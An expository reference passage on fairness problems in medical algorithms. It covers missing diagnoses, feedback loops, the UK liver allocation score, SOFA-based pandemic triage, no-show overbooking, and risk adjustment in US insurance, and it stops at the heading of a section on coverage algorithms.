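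No test on the data can confirm ignorability, and it is often doubtful in medicine because doctors act on information that the model's inputs leave out. Van Geloven and colleagues give an example from PREDICT, a New Zealand study of more than 400,000 people. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model estimates an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. If the same woman is entered as not taking the medication, the estimate falls to 8%. This is probably because earlier high blood pressure, which the model did not include, led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the risk. Training only on people not taking the drug would produce much the same misleading 8%. Randomized trials avoid this problem, but they tend to be small and to exclude many of the patients a hospital treats.

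### Thin records and missing patients

The examples so far assumed that the model had a complete record of everyone's illnesses. Real records come from visits, so they may omit illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the illnesses people reported with the diagnoses in their records for 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US government research program that links surveys to medical records. For 29 of 37 conditions, the diagnosis was missing significantly more often among people who had delayed care or had trouble affording it. Among people who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with these access problems and 41% of the others.

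The researchers then trained a model to predict who would receive a new diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years. It caught 66.4% of new cases among people without access problems, 58.2% among people who struggled to afford care and 57.0% among people who had delayed it. AUC, a common accuracy measure, did not differ significantly between the groups. It is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A developer who compared only AUC could therefore have missed the gap in detected cases.

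When Zink and colleagues added the self-reported illnesses to the inputs, the share of cases caught among people with affordability problems rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, which suggests that missing information caused much of the shortfall. The difference in the records was modest. After adjustment for the type of condition, poor access lowered the chance that a reported illness appeared in the record by about 1%, or 2% if the search covered only the past year. The study counted only diabetes that a doctor had recorded, so its results don't cover undiagnosed cases.

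Researchers could count those cases in UK Biobank, a British research project that took blood from every participant at enrollment, whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Among people with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for poor kidney function and 62% for anemia. A single blood test does not establish a diagnosis, and doctors may reasonably leave a borderline result alone. But even after two abnormal results in primary care at least 90 days apart, only 24% of people with untreated, unrecorded anemia had it recorded within a year.

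The researchers trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on blood results, and had each model choose which 10% of undiagnosed people to test. The models trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases, depending on the disease. For diabetes, the whole difference came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their undiagnosed cases, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. The model trained on blood results selected 74% of undiagnosed non-white participants, and about 3% of those selected had diabetic-range results. Part of the difference may also come from the blood test, which can read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

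A count of diagnoses used in place of a cost label is also a proxy, and its bias can run in a surprising direction. Jeong and colleagues found that doctors recorded anemia more often in groups they might be expected to miss. Within five years, the diagnosis rate was 11 percentage points higher in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived, and 14 points higher in non-white than in white participants. Severity did not explain either difference. Testing models against later diagnoses can also lead developers to choose the wrong one. Of four anemia models trained on different labels, the best at predicting later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anemia.

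People who never reach a hospital leave no record there. If S = 1 marks those who do, the model estimates E[Y | X, S = 1], but a hospital that wants to use it for everyone in the area needs E[Y | X]. The two differ when something outside X, such as income or disability, affects both who comes in and how they fare. Poor patients might look too sick in the data if they come only in emergencies, or too healthy if the sickest stay away.

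*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives a way to estimate how bad this could be. The method averages the model's errors over the recorded patients after multiplying each error by two factors. One factor is larger for types of people who are rarer in the hospital's data than in the population, according to sources such as a census. The other allows for the worst case on causes of selection that those sources do not fully cover. The result is an upper limit on the average error in the whole population. It holds only if every type of person appears in the data at least occasionally. Because it limits an average, it could be acceptably low even if the model does badly on a small group.

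### When a low score leads to another low score

After a hospital starts acting on a model's scores, its decisions become part of the data used to train the next version. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, describes an outcome feedback loop, in which a decision changes the outcome later used to train the model. In a sampling feedback loop, decisions change who appears in the data, and a group can shrink with each round of training until it disappears.

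The two groups of 100 can illustrate how an outcome loop could work. Suppose extra care adds $1,500 to the yearly bill of everyone admitted, and the hospital fills its 70 places again using the latest spending. One woman from B who missed out the first time has worsened from level 5 to level 6, and her spending has risen to $9,000. Patients from A at level 4 would have cost $8,000 each without the program, but they cost $9,500 with it. The same 70 people keep their places, and she misses out again, although nobody has greater need. If the data had excluded the program's costs, she would have ranked above 30 of those 70 people.

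The loop can also hurt the patients who get the extra care. If that care prevents expensive hospital stays, their spending falls, which lowers their scores, and they may lose the help that kept them well. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) warns that retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for a model that has become inaccurate, can bias the new score because those data already contain the effects of the old one.

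Monitoring accuracy may not reveal the harm either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, then decides to reserve it for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors lose the treatment because they have the worst outlook, even though their tumors respond to it best. They then die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUC goes up.

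Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is a general pattern. In one case, a hospital has been giving everyone a treatment that helps every type of patient. If it starts using a model to restrict the treatment to patients with a good outlook, the excluded patients do worse, while the model's AUC stays the same or rises. In another case, nobody has been getting an effective treatment. If a model directs it to high-risk patients, their outcomes improve, but the AUC can fall. A hospital that judged models only by accuracy might therefore keep the harmful model and withdraw the useful one.

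The proof assumes a single yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, and the simulations use invented patients. The reanalysis of cost errors described above comes closest to measuring such a loop in a care management program. Its results are consistent with the first step, but it did not follow any patients through a second round of scoring.

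## When does maximizing health outcomes disadvantage high-risk patients?

A hospital that stops ranking patients by cost still has to choose a health outcome to rank them by. That choice changes which patients come first, even when every forecast is right. Suppose three people need the same donor organ, and their doctors know exactly how long each would live with and without it.

| Candidate | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Total years gained | Years gained within five years |
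|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 24 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Ranking patients by urgency puts C first, because C would die soonest without the organ. Ranking them by total years of life gained puts B first. A hospital that counts only the years of life gained within the next five years would rank A first and B last, even though B stands to gain the most overall.

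Over a window of w years, a person who would live T₀ years without the organ and T₁ years with it gains min(T₁, w) − min(T₀, w) years. B would survive four years without the organ, so a five-year window counts only one of the 20 years B gains. B overtakes C when the window reaches five and a half years, and A when it reaches nine.

For real patients, a model estimates the chance of being alive at each time t, S₁(t) with a transplant and S₀(t) without one. The expected gain is the area between the two curves up to the end of the window:

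gain = ∫₀ʷ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

### The UK liver score

Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs in the UK, has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by benefit, which favors those who would gain the most extra time alive from a transplant. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the service also considered ranking by need, which would favor the sickest patients, and by utility, which would favor those likely to live longest after a transplant.

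The Transplant Benefit Score is a patient's expected survival over five years with the liver on offer minus their expected survival over the same period without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 patient characteristics, including age, and six donor characteristics that go into the score. The score covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half of the total. When a donor's heart has stopped, doctors at a nearby transplant center choose the recipient.

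In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the service developed the score. They built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant, then simulated who would have received livers in a group of patients whose data had not been used to build the models. They compared ranking methods on waiting-list deaths and years of life, and ranking patients by the difference between the two models' predictions performed best.

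Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the window is five years long because the developers had no data for a longer period. They quote a patient group that warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the five-year cap would understate what younger patients gain.

The warning was correct. Researchers in Edinburgh later modeled the score using data from 1,808 patients assessed at Scotland's transplant unit. Patients aged 60 or over had the same median disease severity as those aged 25 to 49, but their median score was 1,317 days, against 706 for the younger group. Predicted survival for the older patients was 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one, compared with 861 and 1,573 days for the younger patients. The score counted survival only up to five years, or 1,826 days,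 so both groups were near the maximum after a transplant, and the decades a younger patient might live beyond that were not included.

As Narayanan and colleagues point out, the cap makes expected survival after a transplant nearly the same for most patients, about four and a half years. The score therefore ranks people mainly by how soon they would die without a transplant. This is close to ranking by urgency, a goal the score's designers rejected. Candidate C would probably not benefit in practice, because the UK waiting list is meant for people whom doctors expect to live at least five years after a transplant.

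Younger patients had waited longer even under the old system, in which transplant centers chose among their own patients by need. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that people aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than people over 60, and that the gap had since grown to 156 days. Many of the younger patients were born with liver disease or developed it early, and one, a 31-year-old woman with a rare complication of cystic fibrosis, had been waiting for two years. In the Edinburgh results, many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach a score at which an offer was likely, while some older patients could reach it with disease too mild to qualify for the list. Those results suggest that a liver specialist overstated the problem when telling the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however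 ill.

The service's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, replied that it had to prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. Allen and colleagues found evidence for this defense. Waiting-list deaths fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Death rates also became more equal across age groups, which means older patients had been doing worse before. However, the service had asked the score's designers for both the fewest deaths and the longest survival from the day of listing, and a score that stops counting survival at five years measures long survival poorly.

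The fall in deaths is also hard to credit to the score alone, because the UK moved from regional to national sharing of livers at the same time. The improvement did not hold in every later year. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The share has ranged from 6% to 12% since then, a period that includes the pandemic.

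For patients with liver cancer, the prediction itself was wrong. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, added cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This lowered the patients' chance of being offered a liver, because the model predicted that a small cancer would roughly double their survival without a transplant. During the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. They were 58% more likely than other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 22% to 106%).

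The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways, which made cancer itself appear to prolong survival in the model. In *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) responded to the criticism on behalf of transplant clinicians. A reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay summarizes the clinicians' case: young cancer patients tend to have more stable livers, and cancer often returns after an early transplant. That could justify a lower rank for some of these patients, but it doesn't justify a model that predicts longer survival if a patient develops a tumor.

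NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022, partly to correct the problem with cancer, but kept the five-year window. In May 2023 it removed inpatient status from the score for patients without cancer. British Transplantation Society president Krishna Menon, who co-wrote the clinicians' response, told BBC News that any adjustment in favor of one group would disadvantage another. This is true whenever the number of livers is fixed, even if the adjustment corrects a mistake.

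A formal review followed in 2025. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked the service to reconsider the weight given to age and to count quality of life, since some people spend years on the list too ill to work. The reviewers accepted much of this in their draft. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to that draft, the reviewers recommended a new score based on need, with measures of quality of life, an appeals process, and no use of age as an unadjusted variable. They also found that the service had still not made some agreed adjustments after more than five years.

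Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the cancer critique, would help lead its implementation. The service does not appear to have announced a replacement score since.

### Triage scores in the pandemic

When hospitals feared running out of ventilators in 2020, many US states had crisis plans that ranked patients by their chance of survival. Most of the plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), in which a clinician gives a patient zero to four points for each of six organ systems. A higher total means a greater risk of death, so the plans gave patients with higher totals lower priority.

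*Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana et al., 2021) tested whether the SOFA score was equally accurate for Black and White patients. The study used the records of 113,158 people with sepsis or acute respiratory failure admitted to 27 hospitals between 2013 and 2018. SOFA predicted more deaths among Black patients than occurred, and fewer among White patients. In a simulated triage, this error wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest-priority group. A more detailed score based on laboratory tests separated survivors from non-survivors better (AUC 0.76 vs. 0.68), but it erred in the same direction.

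Part of the explanation seems to be creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function that contributes up to four points to the score. Chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, can keep creatinine high for years in someone who is in no immediate danger, but the score treats this like sudden kidney failure. Removing creatinine from the score reduced the racial error.

Unlike the cost algorithm, SOFA was not calibrated within each racial group. The plans were meant to save the patients most likely to survive, but the score misjudged Black patients' chances of survival, so giving them lower priority was a mistake by the plans' own standard.

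*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation Algorithm* (Gershengorn et al., 2021) applied a SOFA-based plan to 1,127 patients at two Miami hospitals during the pandemic and found no significant difference in priority by race or ethnicity. This result is more reassuring, but the two findings are compatible. If a hospital's Black patients are less likely to die than its White patients, an accurate score would give them higher average priority, but a score that exaggerates their risk can give both groups the same average priority. Both studies applied triage rules to stored records, so neither shows that anyone lost a ventilator because of the score.

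### Double-booking patients who may not come

To avoid losing time to missed appointments, some clinics use a model to predict which patients won't show up. The scheduling software then double-books the patients most likely to be absent. It minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and doctors' overtime. This objective seems harmless because it counts every patient's minutes equally.

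*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani et al., 2022) used data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients did. In the simulations, the standard scheduling method put Black patients in double-booked slots more often, and they waited about 30% longer than other patients.

Double-booking makes patients who do attend wait longer. Suppose a clinic books two patients into the same 20-minute slot, each with a predicted 60% chance of attending. One of them never misses an appointment. There is a 60% chance that the other patient also attends, and if so, an even chance that she is seen second. Her expected wait is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6 minutes, while a patient booked alone would expect no wait if the clinic is running on time. She waits because people with similar records often miss appointments. If long waits discourage patients from coming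 back, the next model will be trained on more missed appointments.

The researchers' remedy was to change the objective. In place of the total wait, their version minimizes the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest, along with idle time and overtime. If W_g is the average wait in group g, the waiting term becomes

max over groups g of W_g

The software can lower this term only by helping whichever group is worst off at that point. In the simulations, this removed the racial gap while keeping most of the efficiency gained from the predictions. The result comes from one clinic's data, and the method requires data on each patient's race. Still, the result weakens the case for the standard schedule, since the clinic could avoid most of the unequal waiting with little loss to itself.

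### Who should get the organ?

People who accept every number in the transplant example can still disagree about who should get the organ. Those who want the greatest total benefit would give it to B, who would gain 20 years of life, while C would gain only 1.5. C must then accept an early death so that a stranger can live much longer. Supporters reply that someone also dies under every other choice, and that B's years matter as much as anyone's. The usual objection is that some patients would gain little because they are disabled or have had poor care all their lives, and a rule that counts only gains disadvantages them further. Narayanan and colleagues add that algorithms tend to maximize total benefit partly because it is easy to calculate, and they argue that a health system should adopt this goal only through a democratic decision.

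Others would give priority to the worst off. In *Equality and Priority* (1997), the philosopher Derek Parfit described the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This view gives extra weight to C's benefit, but C may still have to give way to someone who would gain far more. A year for C would have to count more than 13 times as much as a year for B for C to come out ahead, and a year for A would have to count more than four times as much. Under a strict rule of treating the sickest first, B would lose 20 years so that C could gain 18 months.

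It is also unclear who the worst off are. C is closest to death, but a 25-year-old with an inherited liver disease has lived far fewer years than a sicker 70-year-old. The patient group that objected to the liver score in 2015 argued that younger patients had not yet had the chance to live their lives. NHS Blood and Transplant has since decided to favor the young in heart transplants. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children will get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts from December 2026, after doctors and families protested that children were waiting five times as long as adults.

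A third view is that each person has an equal claim to live and should have an equal chance. John Taurek defended a version of it in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), where he argued that someone who can save either one stranger or five might fairly toss a coin. A lottery among the three candidates gives C a one-in-three chance, which is more than C gets from maximizing total benefit, but C, the most urgent case, would still lose two times out of three. The lottery would gain 8.8 years of life on average, less than half the gain from giving the organ to B. A waiting list ordered by date wouldn't give patients an equal chance, because it favors people who see a specialist early, and patients at high social risk often don't.

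Real systems mix these principles. In the UK scheme, each liver that reaches the main adult list has a 10% chance, decided by random draw, of going to patients with conditions such as unbearable itching, who can be severely ill without being close to death. The scheme ranks these patients by waiting time because they would rarely be selected by a score based on survival.

Ranking someone like C low is defensible if the health system has openly chosen to maximize years of life and the forecast is sound for patients like C. People who prefer another principle can object to the choice, but they can't call the ranking a miscalculation. The low rank of younger liver patients fails this test if the aim is lifetime benefit. It could pass if the aim is to prevent deaths on the list and the forecasts of survival without a transplant are right, but the treatment of cancer patients before 2022 fails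 under either aim.

An accurate forecast can still be a poor reason to rank a patient low if the hospital could change the outcome. Suppose doctors expect a transplant to give a man only three years because he has no stable home and will probably miss the daily drugs that protect the new organ. That forecast may be right for patients who get no help. But if housing and a visiting nurse would give him 15 years, the hospital should use the 15-year figure when comparing him with other candidates, or explain why it won't provide the help.

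## Why do some patients remain unprofitable after risk adjustment?

A health insurer has to consider whether each member will cost more than the member brings in. If insurers could charge each person a premium equal to that person's expected costs, sick people would be no less profitable than healthy people, but many sick people could not afford insurance. The Affordable Care Act therefore stops insurers in its Marketplaces, where people buy their own insurance, from refusing applicants or charging them more because of their health. Under that rule, an insurer can expect to lose money on a member with a serious chronic illness unless someone makes up the difference. Risk adjustment does so for most patients, but some groups still cost insurers more than they bring in.

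### How an insurer gains or loses on a member

In the Marketplaces, risk adjustment moves money from plans with healthier members to plans with sicker ones. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government pays plans more for members with higher predicted costs. Both systems use a formula that turns a member's age, sex and diagnoses into a risk score. Rose, Bergquist and Layton (2017), in *Computational health economics for identification of unprofitable health care enrollees*, simplify the Marketplace rules by assuming that every plan charges a premium equal to the average cost in the market. The insurer's profit on member i is then

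profitᵢ = C̄ × (Sᵢ / S̄) − Cᵢ

where C̄ is the average cost per person in the market, Sᵢ is the member's risk score, S̄ is the average score, and Cᵢ is the actual cost of the member's care.

Suppose the average annual cost per member is $6,000, and people with a particular illness have risk scores 1.75 times the average, so an insurer receives $10,500 for each of them. Their care costs $12,000 on average, so the insurer loses $1,500 per member. If 400 of its 1,000 members with the illness move to a competitor, it saves $600,000 a year. Their care still costs the same, but the competitor now bears the loss.

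High costs alone don't make a patient unprofitable. *Screening in Contract Design* (Geruso, Layton and Prinz, 2017) applied the Marketplace payment rules to a large set of insurance claims. People who took one type of drug for angina, a symptom of heart disease, cost about $24,000 a year but brought in about $25,000.

Gaps between payments and spending arise from how regulators build the formula. It is usually a linear regression whose coefficients minimize the sum of squared errors, Σ(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)², where Yᵢ is a person's spending and Ŷᵢ is the predicted spending that determines the payment. The average payment matches average spending for any group that has its own variable in the formula, but it can be far off for other groups.

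### Which groups the formulas underpay

Risk adjustment formulas include only some psychiatric diagnoses, so many people with mental illness have no variable for their condition. Harvard Medical School's *Managing the Marketplace* describes a study in which the Marketplace formula captured only 20% of people with mental health diagnoses and underpaid plans for the whole group by 16%. The formula for Medicare drug plans captured 56%.

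Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, fitted a payment formula to data on 100,000 people with private insurance and found a gap of the same relative size. Members with mental health or substance use disorders cost $11,520 a year on average, and the formula paid $1,872 too little for them. It paid $293 too much for everyone else.

The gaps are larger for people with several illnesses. *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined By Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment* (Zink and Rose, 2021) used a machine learning method that repeatedly splits people by age, sex and 12 chronic conditions to find the groups with the largest payment errors. In data from 2016 to 2018, the Marketplace formula underpaid by about $2,500 to $2,800 for people with mental illness. For groups with several conditions, such as asthma, heart disease and mental illness together, the shortfall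 ranged from $10,000 to $29,600. No group was overpaid by as much as $1,000. These figures overstate an insurer's typical loss because the method searches for the worst cases and counts patients' own payments as spending.

Medicare's formula did better in the same study, with no group consistently underpaid in all three years. But a group's average can hide opposite errors within it. Bergquist, Layton and colleagues (2019), in *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods*, fitted a slightly simplified version of Medicare's formula to records of 1.5 million patients from 2010 and 2011. On average, it underpaid by $607 for people with mental illness, but it underpaid by $1,026 for those who also had cancer, diabetes or heart disease and overpaid by $415 for those with mental illness alone. An insurer would therefore have reason to avoid some people with mental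 illness and welcome others.

### Avoiding patients without refusing them

An insurer that must accept every applicant can still design a plan that certain people won't choose. It can put their drugs on a tier with high copayments, leave their preferred specialists out of its network, or advertise to healthier people. *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* adds waiting times and authorization requirements to the list. The insurer doesn't need to know which individuals lose it money. Van de Ven and van Kleef (2024) explain in *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research* that general features such as copayments are enough, because people who know what care they need will sort themselves among plans.

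Insurers can use drug lists to discourage unprofitable patients from enrolling, because people with a chronic illness know which drugs they will need next year and can check how each plan covers them. Rose and colleagues tested whether an insurer could identify its unprofitable members from the drugs they took. Their model used 239 drug variables for about two million people and explained 4.6% of the variation in unprofitability. The figure is low partly because most of the variation in one person's yearly costs is unpredictable, but it would be zero if risk adjustment removed every predictable loss.

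The best evidence that insurers respond to such signals comes from Geruso and colleagues, who examined the drug lists of every Marketplace plan in 2015. For most types of drug, patients cost insurers roughly as much as they brought in. The exceptions included a class of multiple sclerosis drugs, whose users cost $61,000 a year on average and brought in $47,000.

The researchers compared each drug class in Marketplace plans with the same class in large employers' plans, which have no such reason to deter sick people, to separate avoidance from ordinary cost control. Marketplace plans were about 30 percentage points (70% in relative terms) more likely to restrict the most unprofitable 5% of classes, meaning that they put the drugs on their most expensive tier, required approval or similar steps, or didn't cover them. They also restricted cheap generics taken by unprofitable patients, which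 the price of the drugs can't explain. A patient taking multiple sclerosis drugs in a typical mid-level plan could owe more than $1,000 a month until reaching the annual out-of-pocket limit, which was $6,850 in 2016.

These results don't show what any insurer intended. Geruso and colleagues stress that the market pushes insurers toward worse coverage of an unprofitable group's drugs, because a plan that covers those drugs better than its competitors will attract that group. The results also describe 2015, and by 2020 the Marketplace formula used some drug claims, so the drugs that signal a loss today may be different.

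The evidence on the other tools is thinner. Bergquist and colleagues cite research in which Medicare Advantage plans cut back services for illnesses that the formula underpaid. *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* favors advertisements in which insurers claim to have the best specialists for a particular chronic disease or mental health problem, but reports that none had been seen in any country with this kind of insurance market.

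### When a social variable cuts the payment

The hotel cleaner from the start of this reference, by contrast, is probably profitable for her insurer, which is paid for a patient with three diseases while she uses little care. The insurer has no reason to drive her away, but a formula built on past spending doesn't pay for the care she is missing.

Suppose people in poor neighborhoods spend $8,000 a year on average, but adequate care would cost $10,000. A formula without a social variable pays $9,000 for them, because better-served people with the same diagnoses spend more. A regulator who wants to help might add a variable for living in a poor neighborhood. Minimizing the squared errors then requires

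Σ (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ) = 0, summed over everyone in a poor neighborhood

so the average payment has to equal the average spending. The new variable gets a coefficient of about −$1,000, and the payment falls to $8,000. Label bias has the same effect here as in the hospital's cost model, where adding postcode improved accuracy but hurt the underserved group.

Bergquist and colleagues measured the effect in their Medicare data, classing the 60% of patients in the poorest postal areas as low-income. These patients cost $9,928 on average, and the formula paid $10,055. Adding a variable for low-income areas cut the payment to $9,928. The poorest fifth of patients fared worst because they already cost $40 more than the formula paid, and the new variable raised that shortfall to $160.

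Payment errors also differ by race. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, analyzed 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare. A formula like Medicare's, which leaves out race, paid $691 more than Black patients cost and $1,088 more than Hispanic patients cost. Adding race would have removed these surpluses and raised payments for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who cost $448 more than the formula paid. A social variable therefore raises a group's payment when the group costs more than its diagnoses predict and cuts it when the group costs less, even if those lower costs result from poor access to care.

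Basing payments on past spending can also perpetuate the restrictions on care that insurers use to avoid unprofitable patients. In an extreme example from Bergquist and colleagues, insurers restrict cancer care so severely that each cancer patient's care costs only $1,000 a year. A regulator then fits the formula to that spending and pays $1,000 per patient, which gives insurers no reason to offer more. Medicare reduces this problem by fitting its formula to spending in traditional Medicare instead of private plans, but access to care is unequal in traditional Medicare too.

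### Three ways to change the formula

Constrained regression forces the formula to pay a chosen amount for a chosen group. van Kleef, McGuire and colleagues (2016), in *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression*, proposed it for groups that have no suitable variable. The regression still minimizes Σ(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)², but only among formulas for which

average of Ŷᵢ over the group = target

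For people with mental illness, the target can be their actual spending, which the regulator can reach by changing the coefficients of variables already in the formula. In Zink and Rose's 2020 study, the coefficient for schizophrenia rose by 180%. For an underserved group, actual spending is the wrong target, so the regulator has to set a higher one. Reitsma and colleagues predicted what each minority group would spend if its members used care like White patients of the same age, sex, county, number of diagnosed conditions and history of disability. For Black patients, this added $518 to the payment.

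Another approach is to correct the data before fitting the formula. In the example above, the regulator would replace the $8,000 of recorded spending with $10,000 and keep the neighborhood variable, which would bring the payment to about $10,000. Bergquist and colleagues tested a 10% increase in recorded spending for low-income areas. Without a variable for those areas, the correction raised their payments by only $25, because the formula had no direct way to allocate more money to them. With the variable, their payments rose to $10,922.

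The simplest method is an add-on, in which the regulator keeps the formula unchanged and adds a fixed amount to its payment for each member of the group. Reitsma and colleagues tested an add-on funded by reducing payments for White patients.

In the table, a negative gap means the formula pays less than the group spends. R² is the share of the variation in individual spending that the formula explains.

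| Study and group | Change to the formula | Gap before | Gap after | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zink and Rose, 2020: mental health or substance use disorder | Constraint | −$1,872 | −$46 | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Bergquist and colleagues: mental illness and another major condition | More diagnosis variables | −$1,026 | −$789 | 11.38% | 11.39% |
| Same group | Constraint | −$1,026 | −$434 | 11.38% | 11.35% |
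| Same group | Spending raised 10% | −$1,026 | −$257 | 11.38% | 11.32% |
| Bergquist and colleagues: low-income areas | Area variable | +$127 | $0 | 11.38% | 11.38% |
| Same group | Area variable, spending raised 10% | +$127 | +$994 | 11.38% | 11.27% |
| Reitsma and colleagues: Black patients | Constraint | +$691 | +$1,209 | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| Same group | Add-on | +$691 | +$1,209 | 12.7% | 12.7% |

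The loss of fit is at most half a percentage point, and even that is a poor measure of insurers' incentives because R² depends heavily on a few very expensive patients. Van de Ven and van Kleef note that one person with a loss of a million euros affects R² as much as a million people with losses of 1,000 euros each. They cite a Dutch study in which adding socio-economic variables removed the predictable profits and losses on those groups but raised R² only from 0.3438 to 0.3440. A regulator who judged the formula by R² alone could have rejected the change as pointless.

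With a fixed budget, any increase for one group has to come from others. When Bergquist and colleagues raised spending for mental illness, the shortfall for people with only heart disease grew from $101 to $214. Payments for richer areas hardly changed, so the $994 surplus for low-income areas was not purely a transfer. The reported averages imply that total payments rose by about 6%, so a fixed budget would allow a smaller increase. A constraint on a group's average can also miss the people who need it most. The constraint that raised average payments for mental illness to match actual spending overpaid by $1,058 for people with mental illness alone, but underpaid by $434 for those who also had another major condition.

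Extra money for an underserved group helps only if insurers spend it on care. Bergquist and colleagues assume that plans will offer better services to attract members who bring in higher payments. That is plausible where plans compete, and insurers seem to cut services for unprofitable groups. But Reitsma and colleagues note that unequal access persists in Medicare Advantage even though payments already exceed spending for Black and Hispanic patients. An insurer may keep the surplus as profit if its members don't leave when care is poor.

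### More detail and more diagnoses

Adding diagnoses to the formula to close gaps like the one for mental illness may encourage upcoding, in which insurers or their doctors record extra or more serious diagnoses to increase payments. *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) raises this standard objection, noting that insurers supply the data. If the formula added $2,000 for mild depression, an insurer could earn the money by searching old charts for the diagnosis, whether or not anyone treated the patient. People who rarely see a doctor have thinner charts to search, so the extra payments might mainly be for patients who already get care.

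Bergquist and colleagues argue that correcting the spending data avoids this problem because it adds no variables. It does so only partly, because corrections and constraints both raise the payment for some existing diagnoses, which increases the reward for recording them. An add-on based on where a member lives doesn't increase that reward.

In *Simplifying and Improving the Performance of Risk Adjustment Systems*, McGuire, Zink and Rose (2020) dropped the drug variables and many of the diagnoses from the Marketplace formula. They added constraints and reinsurance, which pays insurers part of the cost of their most expensive members. The simpler versions fitted as well as the existing formula or better. Reinsurance does little for the cleaner, though, because underserved people seldom have bills high enough to trigger it.

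### Medicare's formula in 2026

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) finished phasing in its current formula in 2026. According to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), the formula is based on diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019. CMS had proposed an update based on 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending, but dropped the proposal and will keep the current formula for 2027.

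From 2027, CMS will try to reduce upcoding by ignoring diagnoses that insurers find by reviewing charts and do not link to a specific visit, except for members who have switched insurers. It still expects changes in how plans record diagnoses to raise risk scores by 2.5% in 2027, up from the 2.1% that CMS (2025) expected for 2026. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* (2026) attributes about $13 billion of the $26 billion increase in 2027 payments to rising risk scores.

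Medicare's formula accounts for whether a member is also enrolled in Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, but it has no variable for housing, transport or neighborhood poverty. CMS's summary of the 2027 changes includes no new payment for social risk. A 2023 rule would have come closer to paying for it by changing the bonuses for highly rated plans. Under that rule, the 2027 ratings were to reward plans for good results among members with low incomes or disabilities, instead of for consistently high scores. In April 2026 CMS restored the older reward. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul* that the overhaul as a whole will pay insurers more than $18 billion extra over ten years.

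## Do coverage algorithms deny care to the patients who need it most?

Risk adjustment affects which members an insurer wants to attract. The insurer also decides which care to pay for after people join, and algorithms now inform many of those decisions. An insurer that treats an average recovery time as a limit will stop paying for care that the slowest-recovering patients still need. These patients often recover slowly because they have several illnesses or nobody at home to help them. Court papers and insurers' own figures give reason to suspect that this happens, but they don't show how often or to whom.

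### How insurers review care

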